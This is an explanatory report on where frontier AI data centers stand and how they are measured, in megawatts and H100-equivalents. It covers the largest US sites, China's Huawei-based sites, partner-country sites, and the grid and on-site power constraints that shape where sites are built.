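# Where frontier AI data centers are built, and what their location means for attack, oversight and bargaining

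## What a frontier data center is and why its location is a choice

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that do work for people elsewhere. A frontier data center is a site with enough specialized chips to develop the strongest AI models, which in 2026 usually means hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more. A few dozen of these sites hold most of the computing power that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use to develop their models. Most are in the United States, and the others are in China, the Gulf, Europe and the rest of Asia. A company chose each location, often with a government's encouragement.

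Much of the public knowledge about these sites comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates their size from satellite images, permits and company statements. It counts buildings as one data center if they run AI chips, share a chip owner or an operator and, as a rule of thumb, are less than 10 km apart. Its directory covers 99 sites, from under 50 megawatts (MW) to more than 1,000 MW. Epoch AI estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, but says the figure could be anywhere from 30% to 79%.

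### What stands on the site

The valuable part of a frontier data center is its chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Google and Amazon also design their own equivalents. Technicians mount the chips in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard rack from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, holds 72 GPUs on about half a square meter of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as 100 American homes use. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly draw about a tenth of that, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

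The chips are packed close together because training a large model spreads one calculation over thousands of them, and they must keep swapping partial results. Short cables link the chips inside a rack, and switches and optical fiber link the racks to one another. Slow links leave expensive chips idle. It therefore makes sense to treat the network as part of the computer, and Epoch AI prices the two together. It estimates that a site costs $38 billion for each gigawatt (1,000 MW) of computing hardware it can power, of which $26 billion is for servers and network and $12 billion is for land, buildings, utility works and everything else.

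Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at these densities fans alone cannot remove it, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the building. Some sites cool this water in evaporative towers, where part of it evaporates and carries off the heat. Others use air-cooled chillers, which work like large refrigerators with fans and consume much less water. Either way, the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors, around the buildings or on their roofs.

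Electricity arrives through a substation, where transformers lower the grid's high voltage. Some sites also have their own power plants next to the data center. If the main supply fails, backup generators take over, and most of these burn diesel. The plans for one Amazon site that serves Anthropic include 238 of them. US air-pollution rules limit diesel to backup use, since a gigawatt of diesel generators could pass the threshold for major permitting within a few hours of running. Companies have often bought enough backup to run a whole site at peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less. Their owners apparently accept that some of the computing would stop in a blackout.

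### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Companies describe the size of a data center in several ways, and the figures do not match unless one knows which measure each company used. IT power is the electrical power that a site can supply to its computing hardware: the chips, the servers around them and the network. It leaves out cooling, lighting and losses in the power equipment. To get from IT power to the total, one multiplies by an overhead ratio:

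total power = IT power × overhead ratio

Engineers call this ratio peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Peak PUE describes a site when it is drawing the most power. Companies more often publish an annual average, which tends to be lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google reported an average of 1.09 for 2025.

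Neither kind of power shows how much calculating a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. For that, analysts convert every chip into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a model from 2022) that would match it. The conversion rests on arithmetic speed alone. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers commonly use for training, so:

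H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Stargate Abilene, an eight-building campus in Texas that serves OpenAI, shows how the measures fit together. One building holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,833 watts per GPU. Switches, storage and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 2,090 watts. For 50,000 GPUs, that is 104.5 MW, close to the 103 MW of IT power that Crusoe, the campus's developer, reported for each building. Each GPU counts as 2.53 H100s, so the building holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. For total power, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. The overhead ratio is therefore 147 ÷ 103, or about 1.43.

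| Measure | One building | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell GPUs | about 50,000 | about 400,000 |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Total power | 147 MW | about 1,180 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |
| Capital cost | $3.9 billion | $31.2 billion |

The campus figures for IT power, H100-equivalents and cost come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which counts the last two buildings as operating since about November 1, 2026. The other figures follow by multiplication. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

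A newspaper could therefore correctly call Abilene an 800-megawatt site, a 1.2-gigawatt site or a site of a million H100s. Even specialists can be unsure which measure a figure uses. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025 without saying which kind of power it meant, and Epoch AI estimated a 90% chance that it meant IT power.

The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW of IT power, a quarter more than Abilene. But it uses Amazon's own Trainium chips, which do less computation per watt, so its capacity is 818,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth less than Abilene's. Power is the better measure of a site's demand on the local grid, while H100-equivalents better indicate what a developer can do with the site. H100-equivalents are still a rough measure, because they assume the manufacturer's stated peak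 speed and ignore memory and network, which affect how much of that speed a real training run achieves.

### Owner, operator and user

A frontier data center may involve three different firms. One owns the chips, another operates the building, and a third uses the chips to run its AI models. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe developed the site, and Oracle does not run it.

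OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing in this way. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' computing, which they share with other parts of the business. Elon Musk's xAI used to be the exception, a company devoted to AI that owned most of its chips, as Epoch AI notes. SpaceX has since bought xAI and now rents out part of the capacity. SpaceX's customers include its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

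Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it, buy its products and compete with it. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first. It has also agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion through 2029 to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. To depend less on its rivals, Anthropic has started a program named Anthropic Direct. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the program as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centers. But outside partners will find the land, secure the power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

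So the company whose model is at stake at a site may own nothing there. Outsiders often cannot tell which company that is, because cloud contracts seldom name a building. The company can also change. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site instead, again with Crusoe, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

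### Training, inference and distance

Training builds a model by running enormous quantities of text and other data through the chips and adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until its output improves. Inference runs the finished model to answer a request. The two have different location requirements, mainly because a user is waiting for the result during inference but not during training.

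The largest training runs now last more than 100 days, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI. No users are waiting for responses during training, so it hardly matters whether the chips are ten kilometers from a city or a thousand. The chips do need to be close to one another, or at least connected by very fast links, so developers have mostly trained each model at one site, though some now split the work across several. *AI's Impact on Data Center Deployments and Operations*, by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, concludes that training opens up remote markets with spare power and space, while inference that cannot tolerate delay has to be close to its users.

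How much inference falls under that last condition is disputed. Epoch AI calculated the delay for a user in New York whose request goes to a model in Texas, about 2,500 km away. Signals travel through fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so the answer takes 12.5 milliseconds to arrive, while the model needs around 10 seconds to write a reply of 1,000 words. The trip from Texas to Tokyo takes about four times as long, which is still very little compared with the writing time. This comparison understates the effect of distance a little, since a chatbot shows its first words well before its last and real traffic passes through many switches. But a delay ten times as long would still be only an eighth of a second. The delay is also small for AI agents, which exchange many short messages with a user's computer. A hundred round trips between New York and Texas would add 2.5 seconds to a job that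 may take minutes.

Broadband Breakfast published a white paper that takes the opposite view, that using models depends far less on power than on network speed, and above all on delay. That is right for services that must react at once. Epoch AI itself names self-driving vehicles and AI-driven video games, which do benefit from a nearby site. But the claim is hard to accept for inference in general, because inference took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025, and half of 1.9 gigawatts is a lot of power to find anywhere.

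### What the chips are doing

There is little evidence on how developers divide their computing, and most of it comes from leaked or partial accounts. In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1 billion on computing for research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Training and research together took more than two thirds of that total. By 2025 OpenAI's spending was split roughly evenly between development and inference. Anthropic put a larger share into development that year, with about $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference, according to Epoch AI's estimate from reported losses and margins.

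"Training" in these accounts covers both the single long run that produces a finished model and the many smaller experiments developers run before they commit to an idea. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of what OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai each spent on computing for research and development. Much of the work that advances the technology therefore consists of smaller jobs, and a company has much more freedom in choosing where to run these than where to run one giant job.

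Frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. Epoch AI's central estimates for the five largest developers total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by which time Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. The rest recommend videos, place advertisements and serve cloud companies' other customers.

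Many sites are used for both training and inference. A building full of Blackwell GPUs can train a model one month and serve customers the next, and Epoch AI's definition of an AI data center covers experiments, training and everyday service. The label "training data center" therefore often describes a plan for the buildings more than a fixed property of them. Sites may become more specialized, since OpenAI argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents need different chips, networks, power supplies and response times. EPRI also expects the balance between training and inference to affect how large data centers become and where companies put them, but it treats that balance as uncertain.

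### What depends on the choice

Companies have considerable choice about where to build a data center. The chips, with their servers and network, make up about two thirds of the cost and can go wherever export rules allow. Most users will not notice how far away the data center is. Electricity is the main constraint on location, but more than one place can usually supply it.

Companies choose sites mostly for cost and speed, but their choices also affect other people. A site's location affects how easily a hostile state, a saboteur or a thief could reach its buildings, its power supply or the models on its chips. It also affects who can see the site from outside, and who can go in and inspect what the chips are doing. It can give leverage to the host government (the one on whose territory the site stands), the government that controls the export of the chips, the chip owner, or the developer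 that could take its next project elsewhere. A choice that makes a site safer may make it harder to oversee. Burying a site, for instance, would protect it but also hide it from outside observers.

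## Where the largest sites are

The five largest AI data centers that Epoch AI has found are all in the United States. Together they have 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 28% of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites in its directory. With cooling and other overhead, the 99 sites could draw about 20 gigawatts at once, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. They usually average 60% to 80% of capacity. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each.

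### The largest sites, now and as planned

The table shows the five largest sites today and the five that will be largest if their builders finish them as planned. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle are in both groups. The planned figures are Epoch AI's estimates from early November 2026. Epoch refers to xAI, which SpaceX has bought, as SpaceXAI. Cursor makes an AI coding tool.

| Site | Chip owner | Users | IT power now | H100-equivalents now | Planned IT power |
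|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | complete |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | outside the top five |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | outside the top five |
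| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | under 636 MW | under 769,000 | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | OpenAI | under construction | – | 1,750 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Meta | under construction | – | 1,632 MW (2028) |

Colossus 2 only recently became the largest site by power. On November 6, Epoch AI estimated its power at 946 MW, less than New Carlisle's, but has since raised the estimate to 1,246 MW. The order of the top two is still uncertain, because Colossus 2 leads by a factor of only 1.2 and Epoch AI thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

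The sites rank differently by computing capacity. In November, New Carlisle had the most power, but Epoch AI ranked it third in H100-equivalents, and it is third now. Its Trainium chips provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2 and 1,240 at Abilene. Among planned sites, Fairwater Wisconsin has the most power, but in June Epoch AI projected that Hyperion, fourth in planned power, would have the most computing capacity from January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That projection is less certain than the power figure because Epoch AI usually has to guess a site's chips from what its owner is buying at the time, and most of the chips for 2028 do not exist yet.

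Any list of the largest sites soon goes out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing about every seven. In August 2024 a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the computing record with 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 has 18 times as many.

OpenAI uses four of the eight sites in the table, while Anthropic and Meta use two each. The table includes no Google sites because Google spreads its chips more widely. As of early June, Epoch AI had observed 13 running Google sites, from Oregon to Ohio, which together held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The largest, at Pryor, Oklahoma, had 310,000, less than half of what Meta had at Prometheus. A developer with many mid-sized sites has less to lose at any one of them, but has more difficulty training a single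 model on all its chips.

### Shares by region

By early June 2026, Epoch AI had observed 39 operating sites with a combined capacity of about 7.7 million H100-equivalents. US sites held 93% of that capacity. A chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, shows world capacity as much less concentrated in the US. The chart's listed sources are Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve.

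| Region | Share of running capacity at Epoch AI's sites, June 2026 | Share of world AI computing, MUFG's chart, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | 75% |
| China | 1.7% | 15% |
| Europe | 0.4% (Portugal) | under 5% (EU only) |
| Gulf | none | part of "other" (5%) |
| Rest of Asia | 4.7% (Malaysia 3.6%, Indonesia 1.1%) | part of "other" (5%) |

Much of the difference comes from how sites get into Epoch AI's directory. The rules in Epoch AI's *Methodology* exclude most sites that opened before 2024 and planned sites where construction has not started. A US site generally needs about 100 MW of IT power at full size, while smaller sites abroad can qualify, which raises the foreign share a little. But foreign sites are harder to find, because news reports and public permits are much easier to get in the United States, and this lowers the foreign share. *Introducing the Frontier Data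 Centers Hub* (2025) announced the directory with 13 sites, all of them American, and coverage of other countries has grown since.

The list has so few foreign sites that a single addition or correction can change a region's share substantially. The June data omitted a 42 MW site in Norway that the cloud company CoreWeave has used since July 2025. Including it would have raised Europe's share from 0.4% to 1.1%. The same data put Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, in northern China, at 130,000 H100-equivalents. By September the estimate was down to 32,000, according to a copy of Epoch AI's data that Globaia (2026) publishes, and the site was assumed to run H20s, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China under US export rules. That correction would cut China's share in June from 1.7% to 0.4%.

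China's true share is certainly higher than that. Three of the directory's 86 sites in September were Chinese, and Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes the low count to the limits of what people can verify from open sources. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise advises reading Epoch AI's Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Chip sales offer a rough check. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, that is about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought another 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Together these come to about 1.35 million, not counting Huawei's older chips or the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies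 bought legally.

In September the directory's 86 sites held 13.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated that this was 44% of the world's AI computing, which implies a world total of about 32 million. On these central estimates, China's share is at least about 4%. MUFG's 15% may be out of date because American capacity has grown so fast, but nobody outside China has a firm figure.

The location of chips does not determine who uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of AI computing by country, notes this about systems that customers use over the cloud. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as the two users of the Lake Mariner site in New York State.

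### China

The Chinese government's national program for locating computing, Eastern Data, Western Compute, aims to send data from the crowded east to western regions with plentiful renewable power and cooler weather. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, traces the program from a planning document of March 2020 to its official launch in February 2022. In the 2000s the state built similar schemes to move water, electricity and gas across the country. The program names eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers. Three of the hubs are outside the west, in the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

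Provincial officials lead many of the groups that oversee construction, and the National Data Administration, created in 2023, coordinates much of the work. By August 2024 the eight hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) of direct investment. A related 2021 plan set targets for new data centers, including 60% rack utilization and network delays under 20 milliseconds.

Companies have mostly built where the program directed them. Alibaba's Zhangbei site is in the Zhangjiakou cluster, and Huawei has large sites in the Horinger and Wuhu clusters. Companies also have commercial reasons to build there. *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, says companies choose Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, for its cheaper land and electricity and its cooler climate.

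The best-documented of these sites is Huawei's at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Work began in October 2023 on three zones, and satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room. All three zones have nearly identical three-story buildings, but Cottier and Bye found far fewer cooling towers in the northern zone and concluded that it probably holds no powerful AI chips. The other two have four finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, which is the reported rate for the wider district.

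Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts them at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, from about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. The true number of H100-equivalents could be between 36,000 and 141,000. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start in late December and bring the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents. A fifth, due in early 2028, would raise the totals to 141,000 and 351 MW. One unconfirmed report suggests that the campus could eventually have 50 buildings.

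Horinger is one of the largest AI data centers in China. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, Huawei's at Wuhu and one run by the company VNET in Ulanqab. Yet Horinger has about as much computing as the world's largest site had in August 2024. Colossus 2 now has about 18 times as much, and that gap has two parts:

1,475,000 ÷ 81,000 ≈ (1,246 MW ÷ 170 MW) × (1,180 ÷ 480 H100-equivalents per MW) ≈ 7.3 × 2.5

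The second factor reflects Huawei's weaker chips, which need about two and a half times as much power for the same computing. China has enough power to run them. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, written for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rate China the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

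Extra electricity cannot make up for a shortage of Huawei chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. If Huawei's entire 2026 output went to a single site, that site would have 60% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Chinese firms make little of it, and Huawei has relied on smuggling and stockpiles of foreign memory. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. US export controls also keep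 the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, so Huawei's processors will probably remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

H100-equivalents don't account for differences in networking and software. Huawei links 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, which makes up for part of the weakness of each chip. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably achieve a smaller fraction of their stated speed in practice. Both effects are small compared with the 18-fold gap.

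The same shortage is a reason to doubt the capacities announced for the largest Chinese sites. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, and Global Times called it China's largest AI computing park. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, a 2-gigawatt campus would need about 950,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will make this year.

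DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, is building a smaller site in Inner Mongolia for at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so the site would have roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger has today. The order is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

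The US government could loosen this limit. In January 2026 it began to consider licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) that the change could permit sales of up to one million chips. That would be more computing power than Huawei's entire output for the year.

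### Sites in partner countries

The table below lists six of the sites that Epoch AI tracks outside the United States and China. The dates and sizes of future stages are projections from June 2026.

| Site | Chip owner and user | Running | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | operator: DayOne | 473 MW | – |
| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 H100-equivalents | – |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave, possibly for OpenAI | 42 MW, 51,000 H100-equivalents | – |
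| Southgate Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 41 MW, 46,000 H100-equivalents | – |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale, for Microsoft | 32,000 H100-equivalents | 470,000 by September 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | G42, for OpenAI | none observed by June | 250,000 around December 2026, 2 million by January 2028 |

Most of the capacity already running is in Southeast Asia. In November, Epoch AI ranked Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, fifth in the world by IT power, although Prometheus has since overtaken it. Nusajaya had 280,000 H100-equivalents by January 2026, more than three times as many as Horinger has today. DayOne has a second site nearby, at Kempas. The Norwegian, Australian and Portuguese sites are each smaller than a single building at Abilene.

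The biggest change under way is in the Gulf, which had no running site in Epoch AI's June data. Stargate UAE, which is under construction, would have more computing power by January 2028 than any site in the world has now. It would then account for about 4% of the 52 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's September data projected for that month. Its growth depends on G42 receiving American chips under an agreement between the US and UAE governments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, ranked the United States and the UAE as the best places to build data centers, largely because big projects move fastest there.

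Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that Europe has 5% of the world's AI computing and describes a scenario in which ambitious policy triples that share by 2031. Even then, most of the new capacity would not arrive until 2030 and 2031, because large sites take years to build.

Epoch AI's figures exclude projects that companies have announced but not started, so gigawatts promised by a government may not appear on the map for years. Construction has begun at Sines and in the UAE, but the later stages at both sites are less certain than the first. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, but the site now has the largest planned capacity of any that Epoch AI tracks.

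## How access to electricity decides the site

Developers can build a data center in one to two years, but connecting it to the US grid takes three to seven, according to the Dutch bank Rabobank. They therefore choose sites largely by time to power, the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its chips. They can shorten it by finding a utility with spare capacity or building their own power plant.

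### The wait for the grid

A developer first asks the local utility for a certain amount of power by a certain date. Filing a request costs little, so the queues contain many projects that nobody will build. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) dismiss 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Texas now requires applicants to document that they control the site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and speculative filings have begun to slow.

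The grid operator then studies whether its lines and power plants can serve the newcomer. The basic sum is:

spare capacity = firm supply − peak demand − required reserve

*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add barely 15 gigawatts of firm supply a year, while data centers add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026 alone. Firm supply is the output planners can count on when the grid is under strain, so it includes only part of the rated power of solar farms and batteries. The paper forecasts that the country's spare capacity will run out by 2027. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest, already fell short in its auction for 2027–28, securing a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%, a gap of about 6.5 gigawatts.

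If there is too little capacity, someone has to build substations, lines or power plants, and the equipment is scarce. Gas turbines and the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months. In some regions, the most efficient kind of gas plant takes four to six years from planning to operation. A utility that agreed to deliver 500 MW in 2027 may therefore delay delivery until 2029. The developer often has to post a large deposit or promise to pay for the power even if it doesn't use it, while the utility may owe nothing for being late.

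### Power plants next to the data center

The alternative to a grid connection is on-site generation, also called behind-the-meter power. Developers who choose it now typically ask for power in 2027 or 2028, while grid connection dates are slipping toward 2030. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Most projects burn natural gas in turbines or engines, and some use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it.

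Many of the gas plants planned for US data centers will probably never run. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, counted 189 gigawatts of planned gas power at these sites in mid-2026, about twice the figure six months earlier, according to Human Progress. Historically, only about 30% of proposed US gas projects have reached operation. At that rate, about 57 gigawatts would start operating.

Oracle's Stargate site in New Mexico shows how permitting and gas supply can delay a data center's power. Oracle first planned two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for much stricter permitting. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. But fuel cells also need gas, and the site had no pipeline.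 The state land office refused to let one cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power from 2027 to 2029, but Epoch AI's more recent estimate, from November, is that 1,750 MW will be running in 2028.

A power plant that serves a single customer also has no other plants to back it up when it fails. The grid spreads that risk over many plants, and matching its reliability on one site is extremely expensive. Some developers accept lower reliability. Meta designs many of its AI data centers to run 99% of the time, which allows about 88 hours of outage a year, and gives them no backup generators.

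An AI data center's power draw can also swing widely within a short time, and the International Energy Agency warns in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that these swings can stretch the technical capabilities of on-site plants. A grid connection helps absorb them, and Amazon's cloud business told Latitude Media that it wants to "get back to being grid-tied". Most developers treat their own plants as a temporary supply until the grid is ready, although Meta designed its Ohio campus never to connect to PJM.

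Texas has written rules that let large sites connect even where the power lines can't always meet their full demand. ERCOT's board approved one option in June 2026. It lets a 1,000 MW campus connect where the lines could supply only, say, 100 MW, as long as the campus never draws more than that from the grid and generates the rest itself. Under another option, a site without its own power plant connects at full size but lets ERCOT reduce its power use when the lines are full.

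Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that this kind of flexibility could free 76 gigawatts if data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25% at peak times, the equivalent of about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. He also points out that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Batteries can cover some of those hours, but they run down after a few hours.

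Nuclear power is slower. Amazon has a 20-year contract for 1,200 MW at a site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, but it won't receive the full amount until 2032. Data center companies have also signed conditional agreements for 45 GW from small modular reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but these reactors are not yet in wide commercial use.

### Why delay costs more than expensive power

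Take a site with one gigawatt of IT power and 20% overhead, running at full load all year:

1 GW × 1.2 × 8,760 hours ≈ 10.5 TWh

10.5 TWh × $60 per MWh ≈ $0.63 billion a year

At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, spread evenly over five years, the site itself costs $7.6 billion a year.

| | Power at $60 per MWh | Power at $120 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Site, per year | $7.6 billion | $7.6 billion |
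| Electricity, per year | $0.63 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $8.9 billion |

Doubling the price of electricity raises the total by about 8%. The example is crude, because it ignores interest and staff, and because buildings last longer than five years. But a fuller model from Epoch AI, which includes financing, taxes and maintenance, gives a similar result. With hardware running at 71% of capacity and power at $83.40 per MWh, the model's total is $8.5 billion a year, of which electricity is about $0.6 billion, or 7%.

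Delay costs far more than a doubled electricity price. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, estimates in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) that a big cloud company earns $3.5 million in revenue per megawatt each quarter. For a gigawatt, that is $3.5 billion a quarter, as much as the doubled electricity price would add in five and a half years. Not all of that revenue is profit, and rental prices for chips could fall. But even if a fifth of the revenue were profit, opening one quarter late would cost more than a year of doubled prices. Developers therefore have good reason to pay extra for power that arrives sooner.

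### Colossus and Hyperion

xAI's first Colossus site, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known case of a developer that did not wait for the grid. The company set up gas turbines beside the building and had a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. A year after its launch in August 2024, Colossus had doubled to 200,000 GPUs and was still using gas generators while it waited for the local utility to supply 300 MW, according to EPRI. People living nearby paid part of the price. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in surrounding neighborhoods.

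Meta went through a utility for Hyperion, its site in Louisiana, which spared it from running a power plant itself. SynMax credits the utility, Entergy, and the state's utility commission with a much more efficient approval process than is typical in PJM's territory or Texas. Even so, Epoch AI does not expect the first phase to run until January 2028. Hyperion also needs far more power than Colossus did, about 1.6 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. The existing grid could not absorb that demand, so new plants had to be built. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the site as built around dedicated, utility-scale gas plants.

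### How late the 2026 projects are

In April 2026 the Financial Times used SynMax's satellite data to estimate that about 40% of US data center projects due that year risked finishing more than three months late. The projects at risk included some for Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Construction had not begun on 60% of the projects due in 2027. Industry executives blamed permits, local opposition and shortages of labor, power and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*.

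OpenAI, Oracle, SB Energy and Nebius told the newspaper that their projects were on schedule. Nebius's statement calls for caution because its New Jersey campus was due to have 100 MW by the end of 2025, but satellite images from mid-December suggest that only about 25 MW was running.

Another research firm, Sightline Climate, was more pessimistic. It counted 140 projects due in 2026, with 16 gigawatts of demand, and expected 30% to 50% of them to be delayed (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). Projects totaling up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

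Knuhtsen and colleagues reject this account. They say that Sightline took publicity from inexperienced developers at face value, and that the two biggest cloud companies alone have more under construction than Sightline counted for the whole country. Their forecast of how much the big cloud companies would build themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months. SemiAnalysis and SynMax both sell their construction data, so neither is neutral.

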